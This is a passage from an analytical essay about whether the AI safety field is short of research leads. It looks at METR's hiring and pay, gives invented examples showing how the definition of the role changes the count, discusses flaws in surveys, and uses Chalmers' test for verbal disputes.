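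This is the best evidence in METR's advertisements that a missing lead could hold up other hiring. But METR wanted one person to both choose the stream's projects and supervise its researchers, so even this vacancy doesn't show whether METR found it harder to hire for agenda-setting or management.

In another March version, METR told people who had applied for its engineer, scientist or stream lead posts that they did not need to apply again, because it was merging all applications for research roles. Its priorities also changed while the advertisement was online. A further version listed four streams and described the one measuring models' capabilities as paused. By June, METR (2026) was mainly hiring for a stream that runs and improves its evaluations, which it said depended much more on research execution and software engineering than on research science.

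METR's June job feed had no separate post for a lead. METR might have hired one, promoted a colleague, decided it didn't need one, or kept looking among the merged applications. A count of vacancies would include one research post, but wouldn't show how many people METR wanted or in which roles.

METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, which was online in August, described the work in more detail. The new hire would run models on tasks, check the results, report them and build software to make evaluations faster. METR required strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail. It listed research taste and project management only as "nice to haves", and didn't ask for experience managing people.

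METR needed this work because it wanted to run many more evaluations, reliably and quickly enough for regulators to use them. So when Barnes complained of a shortage, the need METR described most clearly was for senior individual contributors, or for strong engineers who could soon become them. METR had already named researchers and engineers with substantial machine learning research experience as its main bottleneck in an older hiring post, *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*.

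METR's usual hiring process also seems better suited to finding these people than to finding agenda-setters. It uses code screens, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. Two days may be enough to see whether someone can find a fault in unfamiliar software, but most of MATS's interviewees in 2024 thought identifying a strong Connector usually took weeks of conversation. However, METR can also judge potential leads by their published research, which its advertisement for a lead invited candidates to show.

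METR could still have had a shortage of agenda-setters or team managers. Barnes wanted a team many times its current size, and a team that grew from 35 people to 200 would need more of both. Her claim may have been about that future organization, while the advertisements mostly covered the next few hires.

### What the $503,000 figure shows

The salary in the Business Insider article closely matches the top of the range in METR's June advertisement, $285,548 to $503,116. The figure probably came from that advertisement, but the match doesn't prove it. ZipRecruiter's *60 Metr Jobs Hiring Near You* includes a METR security engineer vacancy with the same range.

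If the $503,000 figure did come from the research advertisement, it applied to a category that had come to include engineers, scientists and leads. It shows that METR was willing to pay technical staff high salaries, so low pay, which holds back many nonprofits, is a poor explanation for its difficulty hiring. It doesn't show that METR offered an agenda-setter that amount and was turned down, or that no capable team manager applied. The figure wasn't necessarily a limit either, since METR was open to paying "much higher" salaries to very experienced and exceptional researchers.

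METR's other advertisements make it even harder to treat high pay as a sign that leads were scarce. The lead post offered $250,000 to $450,000. In late August, METR advertised $402,048 to $578,583 for the cyberforensics specialist, who would investigate incidents but not lead a team. *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs*, a job site's profile of METR from November, gives a similar top salary for a chief information security officer. These ranges partly reflect what security experts can earn elsewhere, so they don't prove that METR valued leads less.

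Changes in pay for the same job are somewhat better evidence of a shortage. METR's general research advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000 in March, so by June the bottom of the range had risen about 14% and the top about 12%. A shortage, as Blank and Stigler define it, should raise salaries. But METR raised the range for all the merged roles together, perhaps because it had more money or wanted more experienced people. The manager's post from 2024 had a top salary of $555,000, higher than the figure that attracted attention two years later. A separate range for leads, tracked over several years, would be much more informative.

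### New supply or transfers

METR did attract experienced researchers in autumn 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he left because the companies needed independent checks. He doubted that governments would have the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. By November, METR also listed Josh Engels and Ryan Greenblatt, who was well known for his safety research at Redwood Research.

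METR's three new researchers had all worked on AI safety before, so hiring them did not initially add anyone to the field. Whether the field eventually gains anyone depends on where their former employers find replacements.

A transfer can still help with a shortage in the marginal-value sense. If Benton is right that outside scrutiny is important, the same researcher may do more good at METR than at Anthropic. Benton's stated reasons also suggest that METR can recruit some people without matching a company's full pay package. Painter told Business Insider that more AI company employees might join once there was a clear system of regulation, but Benton moved without waiting for one.

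METR lists the three new arrivals as "Technical Staff", along with 24 other people, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote its May 2026 report on AI risk. This makes it difficult to tell whether METR hired three agenda-setters, three people to run experiments or some mixture. Anthropic's title "Member of Technical Staff" creates the same difficulty, though shared titles may make it easier for people to change roles.

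People had already argued about how much of the field's experienced talent METR had absorbed. Barnes estimated that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before joining, and said she tried not to pull people away from other good work. One critic recognized about half the staff as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. The critic thought they would probably have worked on a related project without METR. Barnes accepted that her original wording had overstated her case, but still thought METR had done little to reduce the supply of technical safety researchers, particularly compared with Anthropic.

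Much of this disagreement was about whom to count. Suppose METR hires a doctoral student who has spent two summers on AI safety fellowships. Barnes would count the student as new to the field's technical workforce, while the critic would say that the field already had this person and METR merely decided where they would work. The two counts differ greatly in a young field, where many people spend years in fellowships, part-time projects or grantmaking before they get a permanent research job.

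The two sides also cared about different roles. Barnes had assumed that people would worry most about METR taking technical researchers, since most of its jobs were technical. Another critic thought generalists, communicators and entrepreneurs were more valuable. If someone who could have started an organization joins METR to run evaluations instead, the field gains a senior individual contributor and may lose a founder. Barnes could therefore be right that METR had barely reduced the supply of technical researchers even if her critics were right that it had used up scarce talent.

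When METR was still a small team called ARC Evals, Barnes said its biggest single source of recruits was Redwood Research's courses for newcomers and other community building. Three employees and two people on work trials had come through them. Those recruits were closer to new supply than Benton was, although some might have found other AI safety jobs if METR had not hired them.

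## Why a shortage of "research leads" is hard to measure

Because METR had merged several roles into one advertisement, outsiders couldn't tell which of them it was struggling to fill. Anyone measuring the shortage across the field faces the same problem many times over, and first has to decide who counts as a research lead.

### Between 6 and 276 research leads

A hypothetical field has 500 experienced researchers and 40 openings for research leads. Of the 500, 20% can set an agenda, 20% can manage a team and 30% can work unsupervised. Having one of these abilities doesn't change a person's chance of having another.

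If a research lead needs all three abilities, the number who qualify is

500 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6

If any one ability will do, everyone qualifies except the people who have none:

500 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 276

The same set of researchers amounts to a severe shortage of research leads under the first definition and a large surplus under the second. Under other reasonable definitions, the result falls in between.

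| What a research lead must be able to do | People who qualify | Compared with 40 openings |
|---|---|---|
| Set an agenda, manage and work unsupervised | 6 | 34 too few |
| Set an agenda and manage | 20 | 20 too few |
| Set an agenda and work unsupervised | 30 | 10 too few |
| At least two of the three | 68 | 28 to spare |
| Set an agenda | 100 | 60 to spare |
| Set an agenda or work unsupervised | 220 | 180 to spare |
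| Any one of the three | 276 | 236 to spare |

Published definitions belong in different rows. In the 80,000 Hours career review, research leads propose projects, manage a team and set direction, which is closest to the second row. Rogers-Smith's category included people who run their own projects as well as people who set agendas, so it is closer to the sixth. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a research lead as a recognized expert who asks questions that open up new directions and can take research from first question to publication. It doesn't mention managing people, so it is nearest the third row, although BlueDot warns that its profiles are composites and only illustrative. Comparing the number of openings from one of these sources with the number of candidates from another could show a shortage or a surplus that neither source supports.

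The strictest definition is also the most sensitive to the hiring bar, because the three percentages multiply. If employers raised their standards so that half as many people passed each test, the number who passed all three would fall to an eighth of what it was, or less than one person. Two employers with slightly different standards could therefore disagree about whether any suitable candidates exist.

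### When research vision and people skills rarely go together

Real abilities are unlikely to be independent. In 2024, several people at growing organizations told MATS that people with stronger research vision and taste tended to seem weaker at collaborative skills such as compromise. These employers had been looking for an Amplifier who also had strong vision.

In the invented field, 20 of the 100 agenda-setters can also manage if the two abilities are independent. Suppose instead that only 10 can, and that the field still has 100 people who can manage. If 30% of the 10 who can do both can also work unsupervised, 3 people have all three abilities. The number with at least one ability rises from 276 to 283, because fewer people can both set agendas and manage. This negative correlation therefore widens the gap between the strictest definition and the loosest.

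The employers may have been right about this, but their impression could also have come from which people they happened to meet. In the version with independent abilities, an employer who interviewed only the 180 people who can set an agenda or manage would see a strong anticorrelation, even though the two abilities are unrelated among the 500. Only 20% of the agenda-setters in that group can manage, while everyone else in it can, since that is how they got an interview. MATS reported an impression that several interviewees shared, and nobody has tested it on a wider group.

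Another correlation probably raises the count, because someone who can choose a direction for a whole team can usually choose their own next experiment. If 90% of agenda-setters could work unsupervised, 9 of the 10 who can also manage would have all three abilities, more than the original 6. The anticorrelation alone would lower the count below 6, but the final number depends on how all three abilities are correlated.

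Employers can fill more posts by splitting the job. In the version where only 3 people have all three abilities, 37 of the 40 posts stay empty. Suppose each employer replaces the post with two, one for a technical lead who sets the agenda and works unsupervised, and one for a team manager. Thirty people can do the first job and 100 can do the second, including 3 who can do either. Employers can then fill all 40 management posts and 30 of the 40 technical ones. The number of empty posts drops from 37 to 10 without anyone learning anything new, though employers now have to pay 70 people instead of 3.

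The employers who spoke to MATS found an easier solution. They looked mainly for people with strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety, because existing leaders could supply the vision and taste. In the invented field, an employer who made that change would go from 3 possible candidates to 100. A survey would have recorded a shortage of research leads before the change, but might have recorded none afterward.

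### A surplus that hides two shortages

Counting each role separately avoids the problem of defining "research lead" only if nobody then adds up the counts. The numbers in this second example are also invented.

| Role | People available | Openings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setters | 60 | 5 | 55 to spare |
| Team managers | 10 | 30 | 20 too few |
| Senior individual contributors | 40 | 50 | 10 too few |
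| Total | 110 | 85 | 25 to spare |

The total suggests that the field has 25 more research leads than it needs. Yet 30 posts stay empty, because the 55 surplus agenda-setters can't do the other two jobs. To find the number of empty posts, one has to add up only the shortages:

20 + 10 = 30

A funder who saw only the total might cut support for management training, even though two-thirds of the management posts are vacant. The total would be a fair guide only if people could move freely between the roles.

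Measurement is also difficult because some people can fill more than one role. Suppose 30 of the 40 senior individual contributors are also among the 60 agenda-setters. The three groups then contain 80 different people instead of 110, and correcting the double count turns the apparent surplus of 25 into a shortage of 5. But the same 30 posts are empty as before. The 30 people who can only set agendas are more than enough for the five agenda-setting posts, so all 40 senior individual contributors are still free to do the work that needs them.

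Overlap is more harmful when both roles are short of people. If 5 of the 10 managers were also among the 40 senior individual contributors, there would be 45 people for 80 full-time posts. At least 35 posts would stay empty, five more than the table implies, because each of the five can fill only one post.

An accurate count would therefore need to list posts, people and the roles each person could fill. AI safety doesn't even have a good current head count. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, using sources collected in late April 2026, found no high-quality estimate of the field's size more recent than one from 2023.

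### What the usual indicators pick up

Without such lists, researchers have to infer a shortage from its symptoms, and government statisticians and advisers usually want to see several at once. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) said that no single measure of occupational shortages exists and that vacancies alone don't prove a shortage. The UK's Migration Advisory Committee, which advises on what occupations should have easier access to foreign workers, expects a market in shortage to show high vacancy rates, rising employment and upward pressure on wages. It combines these statistics with evidence from employers and others.

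Combining indicators also requires judgment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, used ten indicators to propose a list of shortage occupations for immigration purposes. It then published an interactive tool that lets users reweight the indicators or move the cutoff and see how the list changes. The institute had official data on whole occupations, but no official statistics separate agenda-setters from team managers in AI safety. Each of the usual indicators also works better for some roles than for others.

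| Indicator | Agenda-setters | Team managers | Senior individual contributors | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Show which employers want a new direction; miss directions that nobody has agreed to fund | Show searches for outsiders; miss internal promotions and research posts on hold until a manager arrives | Show demand fairly well, unless one advertisement covers several hires | Show almost nothing, because an organization that doesn't exist can't advertise |
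| Time to fill | Includes the weeks an employer may need to judge someone's ideas | Shows how hard outside hiring is; misses researchers who reluctantly take the job | Allows useful comparisons between many similar posts; can't separate scarcity from slow hiring | Applies only if a funder records how long a project waits for a founder |
| Pay | Covers too few posts to show a reliable trend | Can reveal scarcity if the duties stay the same | Tracks competition with AI companies; misses equity | Reflects what funders allow, and leaves out the risk of failure |
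| Applicants per post | Shows how many people have ideas, including bad ones | Shows interest from other industries; misses whether applicants can judge research | Mixes people who can work alone with people who can't | Shows interest in incubators; misses people who can't afford to apply |
| Employer surveys | Show what existing organizations want; miss gaps between their agendas | Show a need that employers know well, if the question names it | Show demand for experience, some of which is really a lack of supervisors | Miss organizations that nobody has started |

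These indicators are most useful for senior individual contributors, because many employers advertise similar posts and candidates can often choose between them. They are least useful for founders, who create their own jobs.

A high number of vacancies can also come from slow hiring. When hiring is steady, the average number of open posts equals the number that open each month multiplied by the months each stays open. If AI safety organizations opened five research lead posts a month and took eight months to fill each one, 40 would be open at any time, compared with 10 if they took two months. A field with plenty of suitable people could therefore still have 40 openings.

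*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. In what may be an extreme case, one of the professionals went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. That was more than this person would have expected for a higher-level post in another industry. Interviewees also described employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking hiring the wrong person.

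When an employer is cautious about filling a post, the time it takes is a poor measure of how many people could do the job. The caution may still be sensible, because a bad manager can drive away a good team, and a search may run long because the candidates are weak. The interviews can't show how common either situation is, because most of the professionals came forward after reading or hearing about an earlier article on the same subject, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more likely to do so.

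Large numbers of applicants are just as hard to interpret. One organization in the same interviews received 670 applications for a special projects post, while other posts in the field stayed open for months. One employer routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. Another found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. Recruiters also complained about AI-written applications and candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés.

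None of this was specifically about research leads, and a special projects post probably attracts a broader group than a post for an agenda-setter would. But the same counting problem applies to both. If 100 people each apply for the same 20 posts, every employer sees 100 applicants and the field receives 2,000 applications, but there are only five candidates per post. Even that ratio overstates supply if most of the 100 couldn't do the work.

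Counting senior job titles doesn't solve the problem. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, and 46% had explicitly senior titles such as chief of staff, director or principal. But a chief of staff may have nothing to do with research, and a principal researcher may supervise nobody. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum level of experience. The snapshot also warns that it measures public openings rather than the field's true need, because employers leave many senior posts unadvertised.

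Average pay for research leads can rise even when nobody gets a raise. Suppose that eight of ten leads are senior individual contributors paid $300,000 and two are team managers paid $400,000, so the average is $320,000. If the next year's ten leads include five of each at the same salaries, the average is $350,000. Someone who looked only at the averages might take the 9% rise as a sign of scarcity.

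### Why survey answers can't be divided afterward

Employers know why they rejected their last ten candidates, so asking them should help. It often doesn't, because the questions combine roles.

The *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (Gardiner & Theobald, 2025), published by the British government, is a typical example from outside AI safety. It found that 35% of organizations were struggling to fill AI roles and that senior positions were particularly difficult to fill. Employers most often blamed a lack of work experience (31%) or technical skills (30%). But a "senior position" could be held by a manager of 20 people or an engineer who manages no one, and later analysis of the answers can't show which the employer meant.

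Survey researchers call a question double-barreled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama to handle domestic and foreign policy. Someone who trusts him on only one has no good way to answer, so Pew recommends asking two separate questions.

The same thing happens if an employer has to rate the need for "research leadership" on a scale from 1 to 7. The answer might be a weighted average of two opinions:

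rating = w × need for agenda-setters + (1 − w) × need for team managers

Suppose an employer rates its need for research leads at 5, and this rating is a weighted average of its need for agenda-setters and its need for managers. The employer might rate the need for agenda-setters at 7 and for managers at 3, or the reverse, and weigh them equally. It might also have thought only about agenda-setters and rated that need at 5. The survey records only the overall rating, so an analyst can't recover the two separate needs or the weight between them. Asking more employers doesn't help, because each one adds one rating and three more unknowns.

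Menold (2020) concluded in *Double Barreled Questions* that people may think about one part of a double-barreled question and disregard the other. The study's two randomized experiments compared double-barreled questions with versions that kept only one of the two parts. Average answers differed between the versions, and at least one of the single-part versions was a more valid measure. Respondents took no longer to answer the double-barreled questions, and sometimes took less time.

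However, the evidence against double-barreled questions is weaker than their bad reputation suggests. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* tested a 60-item personality questionnaire on 2,234 people in the United States and Britain. One group answered the original items, about half of which contained two descriptions. The other answered a simplified version in which, for example, "Can be cold and uncaring" became "Can be cold". The simplified questionnaire was no more reliable, and its items matched the intended personality traits less well. Some items became vaguer when they lost their second description.

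This result probably doesn't carry over to questions about research leadership. Cold people are often uncaring, so the second word helps to explain the first. But setting an agenda and managing a team are different jobs, and if the employers MATS interviewed were right, people who are good at one may be worse than average at the other. The personality study still gives a reason not to replace a long question with a short, vague one. "Do you need senior researchers?" is simpler than "Do you need someone who can supervise five junior researchers?", but much less informative.

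Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* used this kind of combined category. In it, 25 people at a private forum rated how valuable it would be for effective altruism to recruit for various skills over the next five years. "Leadership/strategy" came first, averaging 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. Because the survey had separate items for management, respondents may have taken "leadership/strategy" to mean choosing a direction, but they may also have thought of running an organization. They agreed more about this item than about most others, but people can more easily agree that leadership is valuable than agree on what a leader should do.

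Respondents to the same survey put a dollar value on a "senior hire" without being told the role. On average, they thought an organization would need $1.45 million in compensation to be indifferent about leaving a senior post unfilled, and about $455,000 to accept its second choice instead of its first. If everyone had pictured the same job, this would suggest that a second-choice candidate was usually far better than nobody. But the average would also be $1.45 million if half the respondents valued a team manager at $2.4 million and the other half valued a senior individual contributor at $500,000.

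Respondents also had little time to be precise. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several later said it was rushed or very difficult. Their valuations typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. These are also estimates of marginal value, so they don't show whether any organization had a vacancy.

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, so they have a better chance of separating the roles, but they often combine the roles again in their published summaries. When MATS Research reported a scarcity of senior researchers in late 2025, it wanted them to mentor juniors, set agendas and work autonomously, the three abilities in the first example. Its broad definition of research taste also included finding promising directions, scoping projects and setting priorities without constant guidance. An employer who complained that candidates lacked taste might have wanted someone to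 set an agenda, or just someone who could finish a project alone.

BlueDot summarized its conversations with more than ten hiring managers as a need for people who can "own and lead work independently". Leading work and doing it independently may require different people. BlueDot separated the two for engineers, describing engineering leads as people who have led and grown teams, and individual contributors as people who can turn vague requirements into working systems. It offered only one profile for research leads, but the engineering profiles show that employers can answer more precise questions.

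A survey can miss a role even when respondents are free to name any. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed people running organizations in the field, and Barnes reported the results in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025). The hardest profiles to hire included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. None of these is clearly a research lead in any of the four senses.

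Research leads may still have been hard to find. If the respondents answered in their own words, they may have mentioned only what came to mind. In a poll after the 2008 American presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Without prompting, 35% named the economy, but 58% chose it when given a list. A list that included agenda-setters and team managers might similarly lead more employers to report a shortage of both. It could also lead them to report needs they would not otherwise have thought of, so neither format is certain to give the true answer.

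Employers can also be wrong about why they struggle to hire. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2023* (2023) notes that recruitment problems may reflect poor hiring practices or uncompetitive wages as well as a lack of skills. A more useful survey would ask for facts about each role separately, such as how many team managers an employer tried to hire last year, at what salary, how many applicants it interviewed and which requirement the rejected ones failed to meet. Employers would still judge whether applicants met each requirement, but outsiders could see whether research taste or people skills had been the problem.

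### Undefined research and a small circle of sources

Even the word "research" can mean different things in these sources. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that many posts about hiring needs don't define the word. It usually interprets "research" as technical research, but suspects that some numbers also cover legal or policy research.

This could easily reverse a result. In the first example, 30 people could both set an agenda and work unsupervised, which left the field 10 short of its 40 openings. If 15 of those openings were for policy researchers and all 30 candidates were technical, the technical side would have five more candidates than openings. The policy side would have 15 openings and an unknown number of candidates, which nobody could fill in because the review found almost nothing public about hiring at governance organizations.

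Only a few people and organizations publish much about hiring, so the review relies on those that do, including MATS and Kidd. Its account of grantmaking, for example, depends especially on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. The review says this might bias its results in ways that are hard to predict, and asks other organizations to publish their own experience.

More sources are needed, as one apparent confirmation shows. The review treats BlueDot's research as support for MATS Research's finding that the field needs senior people who can work independently and mentor juniors. BlueDot held its own conversations, so its research adds evidence that employers want independent people. It is weaker evidence of a shortage of mentors, because BlueDot mentioned helping junior colleagues only in its profile of engineers. The two organizations may also have interviewed some of the same employers. MATS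 Research held 23 interviews and BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, but in such a small field, these people could come from far fewer than 33 organizations.

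## How the two sides talk past each other

People who argue about whether AI safety has enough research leads usually take one of two positions. Some think capable leads are rare and that money can't quickly produce more. Others think the field has plenty of capable people, and that funders and employers create the shortage by backing too few research directions, asking too much of one person and judging candidates badly.

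### The case that research leads are scarce

Researchers mostly learn good judgment by working with people who already have it, and those people have little time. Suppose 100 people can supervise research well, each can train two others at a time, and the training takes four years. Even with unlimited money, the field would have only 100 supervisors for the next four years, and 300 after that. During those four years, higher pay would mostly move the same 100 people between employers.

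In late 2025, MATS Research reported a limit on mentoring that applied "even when funding exists", which is consistent with this picture. This evidence concerns team managers who supervise research and senior individual contributors hired because their employers lack supervisors.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, made the case for agenda-setters. Africa argued that AI was rapidly automating technical execution, so the main bottleneck was turning vague worries about alignment into precise questions and deciding which directions mattered. Africa thought AI could help brainstorm such questions, but didn't expect it to replace human judgment of them within 18 months (by about September 2027). Africa also wanted the field to stop funding "implementation capacity". A funder who took that advice would have less reason to pay for the kind of engineers METR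 was looking for.

Neel Nanda, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, similarly argued that founders constantly have to make hard judgments with nobody to defer to. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research had started with one. In the replies, the answer depended on whether experience outside AI safety counted.

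### The case that funders and employers create the shortage

One forum commenter agreed that the field needed more research leads but saw "not very many career options" for them. The commenter wrote that large funders' calls for proposals covered a narrow range of topics, and that having to follow a grantmaker's direction partly defeated the purpose of being a lead. Organizations working on related ideas might not exist, and an academic job would involve a lot of teaching.

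The commenter was evidently talking about agenda-setters. If jobs for them are this rare, some people who could learn the role will sensibly choose another career. A lack of funding today could therefore leave too few people able to set agendas in ten years.

Someone who had recently started an AI safety organization argued that a lot of talent went unused because existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to absorb it, and that the remedy was to start more of them. On this account, researchers are plentiful but founders are scarce, so whether it supports the claim of a talent shortage depends on the role.

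Hiring practices may also exclude capable people. Five of the experienced professionals who described trying to enter the field had seen job advertisements that seemed to combine whatever work nobody else was doing. A recruiter had to screen candidates for taste, judgment and a "unique online presence", none of which had an agreed definition. None of these people was talking specifically about research leads. But employers want research taste in both agenda-setters and senior individual contributors, and an employer who can't define it may reject people who have it.

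### What MATS found when it checked

MATS conducted interviews in 2024 to investigate what it called the "oft-repeated claim" that research leadership was AI safety's main bottleneck, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim held mostly for mid-sized organizations that were short of leadership capacity, and soft skills often mattered more than research insight there.

Both sides can use this verdict. It confirms that some organizations lacked leaders, but these were mostly team managers. MATS thought such people were common in the general workforce, so better recruiting and more money should help. The verdict provides much less evidence about agenda-setters, because organizations with a settled direction seldom look for them.

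The later MATS interviews found a shortage of people who could supervise research, which takes much longer to learn than general management. The two studies can therefore support opposite sides without contradicting each other.

### Are generalists or grantmakers scarcer?

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation wrote that "our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people," and argued that research roles weren't the hardest to fill. They said research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts might get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. They partly blamed training programs, which they expected to prepare only about 300 people that year for work other than research.

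Their evidence came from running programs, hiring, and talking to about 30 senior leaders, and they were recruiting for a new program for generalists at the time. They didn't specify how senior the research posts were. If most were junior, there could be dozens of qualified applicants and still a shortage of people to supervise them.

The generalists they wanted included people managers and program managers, and they listed founders among the hardest roles to fill. Someone who says the field lacks generalists may therefore mean the same people as someone who says it lacks research leads.

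Kairos and Constellation disagreed most clearly with Africa about ideas. They thought good technical and policy ideas were waiting for people to put them into practice, while Africa thought alignment research lacked people who could choose the right questions. Both could be right, because the field might have a hundred useful projects ready to start and still not know how to align AI systems much more capable than today's.

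In May, Coefficient Giving made the case for grantmakers. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main partner, Good Ventures, and was advising dozens of other funders. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, 10 to 33 new grantmakers could direct $1 billion. Yet Coefficient Giving often hired fewer grantmakers than planned, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied.

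The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that suitable people were so rare. The person who wrote an earlier version of the appeal had told him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander complained that organizations beg for people and then reject thousands of smart applicants because they had a different kind of person in mind. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired temporary grantmakers, who investigated for a month or two and then directed millions of dollars.

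The May appeal's author replied that many of the jobs suited people straight out of university, but that the team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. New staff would also spend much of their time developing strategy and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than assessing applications. Alexander and Coefficient Giving were therefore partly talking about different jobs, and some of the grantmaker shortage was a shortage of managers.

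### Why plentiful money leaves some roles unfunded

Even with $1 billion available, organizations worth funding may still need money, including those that already have grants. Alexander named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could usefully absorb another $10 million. According to another commenter, Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them.

Coefficient Giving explained why an organization it liked might still be short of money. The organization might want to depend less on one funder, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall below the return Coefficient Giving required. The organization might also have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for a renewal review. In each case, a post could go unfunded even though the funder had money and a suitable person wanted the job.

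A larger budget also doesn't help people the funding criteria exclude. Suppose a funder supports five research directions and caps salaries at $250,000. An agenda-setter with a sixth direction gets nothing whether the budget is $100 million or $1 billion, and a team manager who wants $350,000 still turns the job down. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time recruiting founders. That may have been a good use of their time, but it meant that people with their own ideas had one fewer way to apply.

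A rejected proposal doesn't prove that the funder's criteria are bad. Coefficient Giving's reply mentioned private information that made its author pessimistic about some of the groups another funder had supported. Outsiders can't tell how many rejected projects had similar problems.

### Banning the phrase

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out how much of an argument is about words. He opens with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel went can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

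Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a term means. To test for this, the two sides stop using the term and try to state something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If another word in the new statement causes the same trouble, they stop using that word too. If they can state a remaining disagreement, the dispute was about more than words; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

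The test can fail for very basic words. If the only moral term in a language were "good", its speakers might be unable to state a moral disagreement without it. People can describe the work a research lead does without using the term, so "research lead" isn't basic in this way.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* that he didn't quite understand the distinction Kidd was drawing between founders and researchers. He argued that a research organization's main product is research, so its chief executive ought to spend time thinking about it. He asked whether Kidd meant founders of research organizations or founders of other kinds of organizations.

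Kidd agreed that strong researchers should generally lead research startups, but meant other kinds of organizations, such as training programs and advocacy groups. A narrower disagreement remained over whether people who build the field also need to understand it deeply first. Another commenter thought they do, while Kidd thought they might learn on the job and that the bar "might be surprisingly low". Evidence about how founders of such organizations have done could help settle this.

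Chalmers also points out that people can seem to agree only because they mean different things. A funder, a lab director and an AI company's safety manager might all say the field is short of research leads. The funder may want new agendas, the director may want someone to supervise her staff, and the manager may want experienced people who can work alone. They could agree to support a new fellowship and find out a year later that it helps only one of them.

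This exchange is invented, because no published argument about research leads sets out both sides fully enough. The director of a 20-person lab says AI safety is desperately short of research leads. For the past year she has had the money to hire one, but she has hired nobody. A researcher whose grant application has just failed replies that there are plenty, since he knows twelve who can't get funding.

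Now suppose neither can use the term "research lead". The director says she is offering $300,000 a year and can't find anyone in Berkeley who can both choose projects for six people and supervise them. The researcher says twelve people he knows have each proposed a new research direction, and funders have rejected every proposal. Both statements could be true. She wants someone who can do both jobs, while he is talking about people who want to set research agendas, most of whom have never managed anyone.

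The director and the researcher still disagree about some of the roles, so their dispute is not merely verbal. If it were, the right response would seem to be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*.

The director and the researcher disagree most about agenda-setters. The director thinks most of the twelve directions are weak, and the researcher thinks funders reject anything unfamiliar. "Weak" is as ambiguous as "research lead", so they ban that word too. The director predicts that if someone funded all twelve directions for two years, at most one would produce a result that other labs build on, while the researcher predicts at least four would.

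This reflects a real disagreement about whether money can produce good ideas. Kidd suggested prizes, contests and programs for developing new agendas, and also thought many existing agendas could absorb more people. One critic, discussing ideas for new organizations, answered that "you cannot crowdsource the idea", because important gaps usually stay open when the people around them don't notice them.

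The researcher suggests hiring an engineering manager from another industry to manage a team, but the director objects that an outsider couldn't tell a good experiment from a bad one. The same disagreement has come up on a real forum, where one writer thought AI safety employers would unfairly favor a researcher who had moved into management over an experienced technology manager with a business degree. Someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that the researcher would be the better choice if those were the only candidates, because the researcher could learn to manage people adequately, but the technology manager couldn't learn enough to set good technical priorities.

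That is a strong argument if the manager has to set priorities. But setting a team's priorities is partly an agenda-setter's job, so the reply doesn't show that the experienced manager would do badly if someone else set them.

The director and the researcher mostly agree about senior individual contributors. Both say the people she wants to hire earn more at AI companies. They may disagree about whether she should raise her offer, but both accept that enough people can do the work but too few will do it for $300,000.

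The researcher says four of his twelve would start their own labs if someone gave them $200,000 each. The director expects all four labs to fail because none of the founders has ever hired anyone. The researcher and the director could check after two years which labs still had staff and money.

Chalmers offers a rough test: a remaining disagreement was part of the original one if settling it, either way, would also settle the original. Whether all twelve directions are excellent fails this test, because proving that they are would not give the director anyone to supervise her staff. Whether one person has to do both jobs comes closer to passing. If so, few of the researcher's twelve could fill her post. If not, she could hire one of them along with a people manager, and much of her shortage would disappear.

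Sometimes people can't drop the disputed phrase. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word can have serious practical consequences, such as when a court has to decide whether someone broke a law. Similarly, if a funder reserves $50 million for "research leads", it has to choose a definition of the term, because the definition determines who can apply.

### A form for a testable claim

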